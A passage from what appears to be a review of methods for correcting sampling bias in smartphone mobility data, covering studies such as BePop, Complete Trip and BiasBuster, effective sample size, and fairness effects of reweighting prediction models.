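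The same problem affects their suggestion that middle-income people really move over the widest area. The richest group fell from first to third after the correction, but this could happen just because a few rich users travel very far, which raises an ordinary mean much more than a geometric one.

The researchers checked the model by leaving out a fifth of the municipalities at a time and predicting their cells. Predictions were typically off by a factor of about two (an error of 0.71 in the logarithm). The 94% intervals for the cell averages contained only 43% of the observed values, because they left out differences between individual users. Wider intervals that included those differences contained 91% in a separate test on five municipalities. All of these tests compared predictions with other Movistar records, so they measure only how well the model predicts the phone data. Checking whether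 20.2 km is closer to the truth than 24.2 km would require a travel survey or another outside source.

Ferres and Gauvin also tried a version for analysts who do not know their users' incomes. It used only location and time, and gave a city average of 19.4 km. They take this as a sign that geography captures much of the bias, but this version has the same conversion problem, so the similar total is weak evidence for this. It did worse within groups, estimating a range of 18.2 km for the poorest group, compared with 14.4 km in the full model.

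### Matching daily behaviour as well as demographics

Even a sample with the right mix of ages and incomes can misrepresent how people spend their days. Girardini and colleagues developed BePop, a method that weights phone users by daily behaviour as well as by age and income. It combines Cuebiq GPS data on about 760,000 people in Phoenix, Boston and New York in January and February 2020 with census estimates of each metropolitan area's age and income make-up. It also uses about 13,600 diaries from 2004 to 2019 from the American Time Use Survey, in which people describe everything they did on the previous day.

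The method divides each day into 48 half-hour slots and labels each slot as home, work, a point of interest or an unspecified place. It summarises the day by the time spent in each kind of place, the moves between them and how varied the sequence is. A clustering algorithm then sorts the survey days into four profiles, which are roughly a day at home, a working day, a day mostly at home with some outings, and a day of work and errands.

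Each phone user contributes one randomly chosen day, which BePop compares with the ten most similar survey days. If at least half of those survey days share a profile, BePop assigns that profile to the user. It drops users who have no clear match or whose day is too unlike any profile. This removed 21% of users in Phoenix, 19% in Boston and 16% in New York. Many of the dropped users seemed to spend most of the day in an unspecified place and hardly any time at home, which suggests poor recording.

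The weight for a user in demographic group d with profile b is

w = (N / M) × (n_d / m_d) × (n_b|d / m_b|d)

N is the population and M is the number of phone users. The second factor divides the demographic group's share of the population, n_d, by its share of the phone users, m_d. The third is the same ratio for the profile's share within the group. In Phoenix, days of work and errands made up 23.4% of the survey target but 13.4% of the phone sample, a ratio of 1.75. The lowest income group made up 23.9% of the population and 20.9% of the sample, a ratio of 1.14. If the ratio of 1.75 held within every group, a low-income user with a day of work and errands would count about twice as much as the average user.

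Girardini and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how much the phone data differed from the survey. The table shows how much BePop reduced this distance compared with weighting by age and income alone.

| Aspect of the day | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|
| Time in each kind of place | 14.8% |
| Structure of the sequence | 13.8% |
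| Moves between kinds of place | 2.7% |
| All three combined | 10.4% |
| Overall pattern of moves | 17.1% |

Weighting by age and income alone left nearly 90% of the combined mismatch between the phone data and the survey. The researchers had to guess each user's age and income by drawing both at random from the census figures for the user's home block group, so this result doesn't show that demographic weighting is useless in general. If older people in a block group stay at home more, a random draw is still as likely to label a commuter "older" as someone who stays at home, and giving more weight to users with that label corrects nothing within the block group.

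The time-use survey also supplied both the target for the reweighting and the data for testing it. Only the last row of the table measures something that BePop did not use directly, and that still depends on the same sequences of places. A more independent test used survey days from May to August 2020, after the pandemic began, but it had only 51 respondents in Phoenix, 49 in Boston and 146 in New York. The distance fell by 0.6% in Phoenix and rose by 0.5% in Boston and 2.5% in New York, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

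BePop changed the results an analyst would report. It lowered the average pre-lockdown radius of gyration by 9% in Phoenix, 7% in Boston and 14% in New York. In New York, it raised the estimated number of encounters between people at businesses by 24%, so the lockdown's effect on those encounters also looked larger. Whether the new figures are more accurate depends on how well diaries pooled over 16 years describe early 2020.

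### People who leave no records

Weighting multiplies existing records, so it cannot represent people who have none. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Trip*, acknowledge this limit in their dataset of 28.8 million trips in six Utah counties in 2020. They weighted its 282,508 devices to match each county's age and income make-up. The weighted total for older people, for example, can be exactly right even though all the trips counted in it were made by older people with smartphones.

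Suppose a county has 1,000 residents over 67. The 600 with smartphones each make four trips a day on average and the 400 without make two, so the true average is 3.2. If the data include 30 of the smartphone owners, weighting counts each of them as about 33 residents and gives an estimated average of four trips, which is 25% too high.

Weighting each person also cannot correct a bias that varies between that person's trips. Li, Luo and colleagues compared the trips in their data with official traffic and passenger counts and found that the data included 1.3% of car trips, 2.1% of rail trips and 4.5% of bus trips. Someone who drives to work and takes the bus home has the same device weight for both trips, so the researchers added a second weight for each trip, based on national surveys, traffic counts and public transport statistics.

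After weighting, monthly bus and rail trips had correlations of 0.96 with the Utah Transit Authority's passenger numbers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second weights already used public transport statistics, so some agreement is to be expected. A correlation over 12 months also tends to be high for any series that captures the collapse in travel in spring 2020. Like the comparison with Boston's bus routes, it does not show who the passengers are.

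### Recorded people standing in for unrecorded ones

Weighting assumes that the recorded members of a group move like the unrecorded ones. This assumption can fail with the Santiago filter. By 2016, many Chileans had replaced calls with messages, and someone who still called every day may have had a different job or routine from a neighbour of the same income who did not. Ferres and Gauvin note that the one-call rule may introduce bias before any weighting. People who call more often also leave a fuller record of where they went, so part of the difference in range between income groups could reflect phone use.

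BePop relaxes the assumption by comparing people within the same age and income group, but it can treat gaps in recording as differences in behaviour. Suppose 100 people run errands after work, but 50 of their phones don't record the errands. The data then show 50 people who went to work and ran errands, and 50 who only went to work. BePop would double the weight of the 50 people whose errands were recorded, which restores the right number of errands. But if those people also use their phones more and travel farther than the others, the extra weight makes the estimate of average distance less accurate.

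Correction factors can also be right for a category of places as a whole but wrong for an individual place. This probably happened with the Boston café in the time-use study by Sanchez and colleagues, where estimated segregation jumped after reweighting. The phone data under-recorded rich people's time at restaurants and cafés at noon, so the method gave their visits more weight at all of them. The data for this café already included many rich visitors, and the extra weight made them dominate. The factors were based on a survey of 2,502 people across 11 cities, very few of whom were at a gym or grocery shop in any given hour.

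### Large weights and unstable estimates

A few people with very large weights can determine an average. Statisticians measure the loss of precision by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a fifth of a city's residents are old, but a sample of 1,000 people includes only 20 old people. To match the population, each old person needs a weight of 10, and each of the other 980 people needs a weight of 0.82. The effective sample size is then 1,000² / (20 × 10² + 980 × 0.82²), or about 380, so the correction reduces the sample's precision by more than 60%. An unusual week for one of the 20 old people would also count twelve times as much as an unusual week for anyone else in the sample.

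BePop's weights were much less extreme. In Phoenix, the effective sample size was 65% of the original, and more of the loss came from dropping the 21% of users without a clear profile than from uneven weights. In Complete Trip, the largest 1% of weights made up only 3.1% of the total weight. Its effective sample size of 19.9 million trips still overstates precision, because the trips come from fewer than 300,000 devices and one person's trips tend to be alike.

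Zeighami and Shahabi found that weighting can make an estimate worse overall. The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance

and weighting lowers the first term but usually raises the second. They weighted SafeGraph users by the population of their home neighbourhood divided by the number of users there. This improved estimates of how many visits an area received but worsened estimates of how long people stayed and how far they travelled. Most people go to the same restaurant at most once a week, so visit counts vary little between them. Stays can last minutes or hours, and one heavily weighted visitor can distort the average.

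Their alternative, BiasBuster, trains a neural network on the weighted estimates and the characteristics of each place. If well-recorded petrol stations have short stays, the network will predict a short stay at a poorly recorded one. BiasBuster reduced errors by up to half overall and by up to two-thirds in under-sampled neighbourhoods. Like the multilevel regression in Santiago, it uses data from similar places, so it could hide real differences in how customers in poorly recorded neighbourhoods behave.

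### Weights that outsiders cannot check

An analyst who calculates the weights can at least look for these problems. Joseph and colleagues weighted Cuebiq's data themselves for their study of Boston's free buses. For their study of New York's congestion charge, which began in January 2025, they bought visit counts from another company, Placer.ai, because Cuebiq's coverage had fallen too far.

Placer.ai says it corrects its panel by age, geography and phone operating system, but it keeps the method secret and releases no records of individual devices. Joseph and colleagues say they could not audit the panel as they had Cuebiq's, and that they relied on the company's correction. A buyer in this position cannot calculate an effective sample size or see whether a few devices represent a whole neighbourhood. Adding weights for age or location might correct the same bias twice.

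The missing information matters for one of the study's main findings, that visits to the charging zone from the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods fell by 4.3% while visits from richer ones did not change. A general change in Placer.ai's panel would largely cancel out, because the study uses the same data for the comparison areas. But a change that affected poor neighbourhoods differently in the charging zone and the comparison areas could distort the finding, and only the company could tell whether one occurred.

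### Weighting the data that train a predictor

The corrections described so far adjust averages and totals. A developer could also use the weights in training, so that errors on under-represented people count more. *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models* recommends correcting sampling bias before making forecasts. But there appears to be no published test of whether population weights on phone data narrow a predictor's error gaps between demographic groups. Data for such a test exist, since some next-place models have used records from people who reported their age and gender. A researcher could train the same model on those records with and without weights and compare the errors for each group.

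Weighting should help most when a model's predictions are a compromise between groups. In the first section's example, population weights would move the single prediction for everyone from 11 km to 9 km, where both groups' errors are equal. They would not change the predictions of a model that can distinguish the groups. They also add no information about the poorly recorded group, whereas Kumar and colleagues narrowed the gaps in Texas by adding new people to the training data.

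The closest evidence from phone data comes from BiasBuster, in which Zeighami and Shahabi weighted the samples used to train their network and found only a marginal benefit. They compared neighbourhoods with different levels of data coverage rather than groups of people, and their network estimated visit statistics rather than predicting where someone would go.

*Equality of opportunity in travel behavior prediction with deep neural networks* used the US national travel survey's own weights both to train its models and to measure their errors, but gaps between groups were still common. A simulation in the same study suggests why. It used two groups of the same size, but one tended to have lower values of an input that stood for income. The model missed more of that group's frequent ride-hailing users, and the gap grew as the link between group and income became stronger. Weighting the groups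 to their true sizes would not change this gap, because neither was under-represented.

Other kinds of training weights can narrow a gap by making predictions worse for one group. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets for a prediction task modelled on health care. They tested a common method that weights each record by

(group's share × outcome's share) / share with both

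This weighting makes the outcome equally common in every group, whereas population weights only change the groups' sizes. Suppose 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority have a condition, and the minority is a fifth of the population. The overall rate is 10.7%, so each minority member with the condition gets a weight of 10.7 / 13.5 = 0.79, and the model learns to predict the condition less often for the minority.

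In the simulations, the gap in missed cases narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have concluded that the method worked. A model that predicts who will need a bus could fail in the same way if one group actually takes the bus more often. If the records instead missed many of that group's bus trips, making the group appear to ride less than it does, the same weights could partly correct the error.
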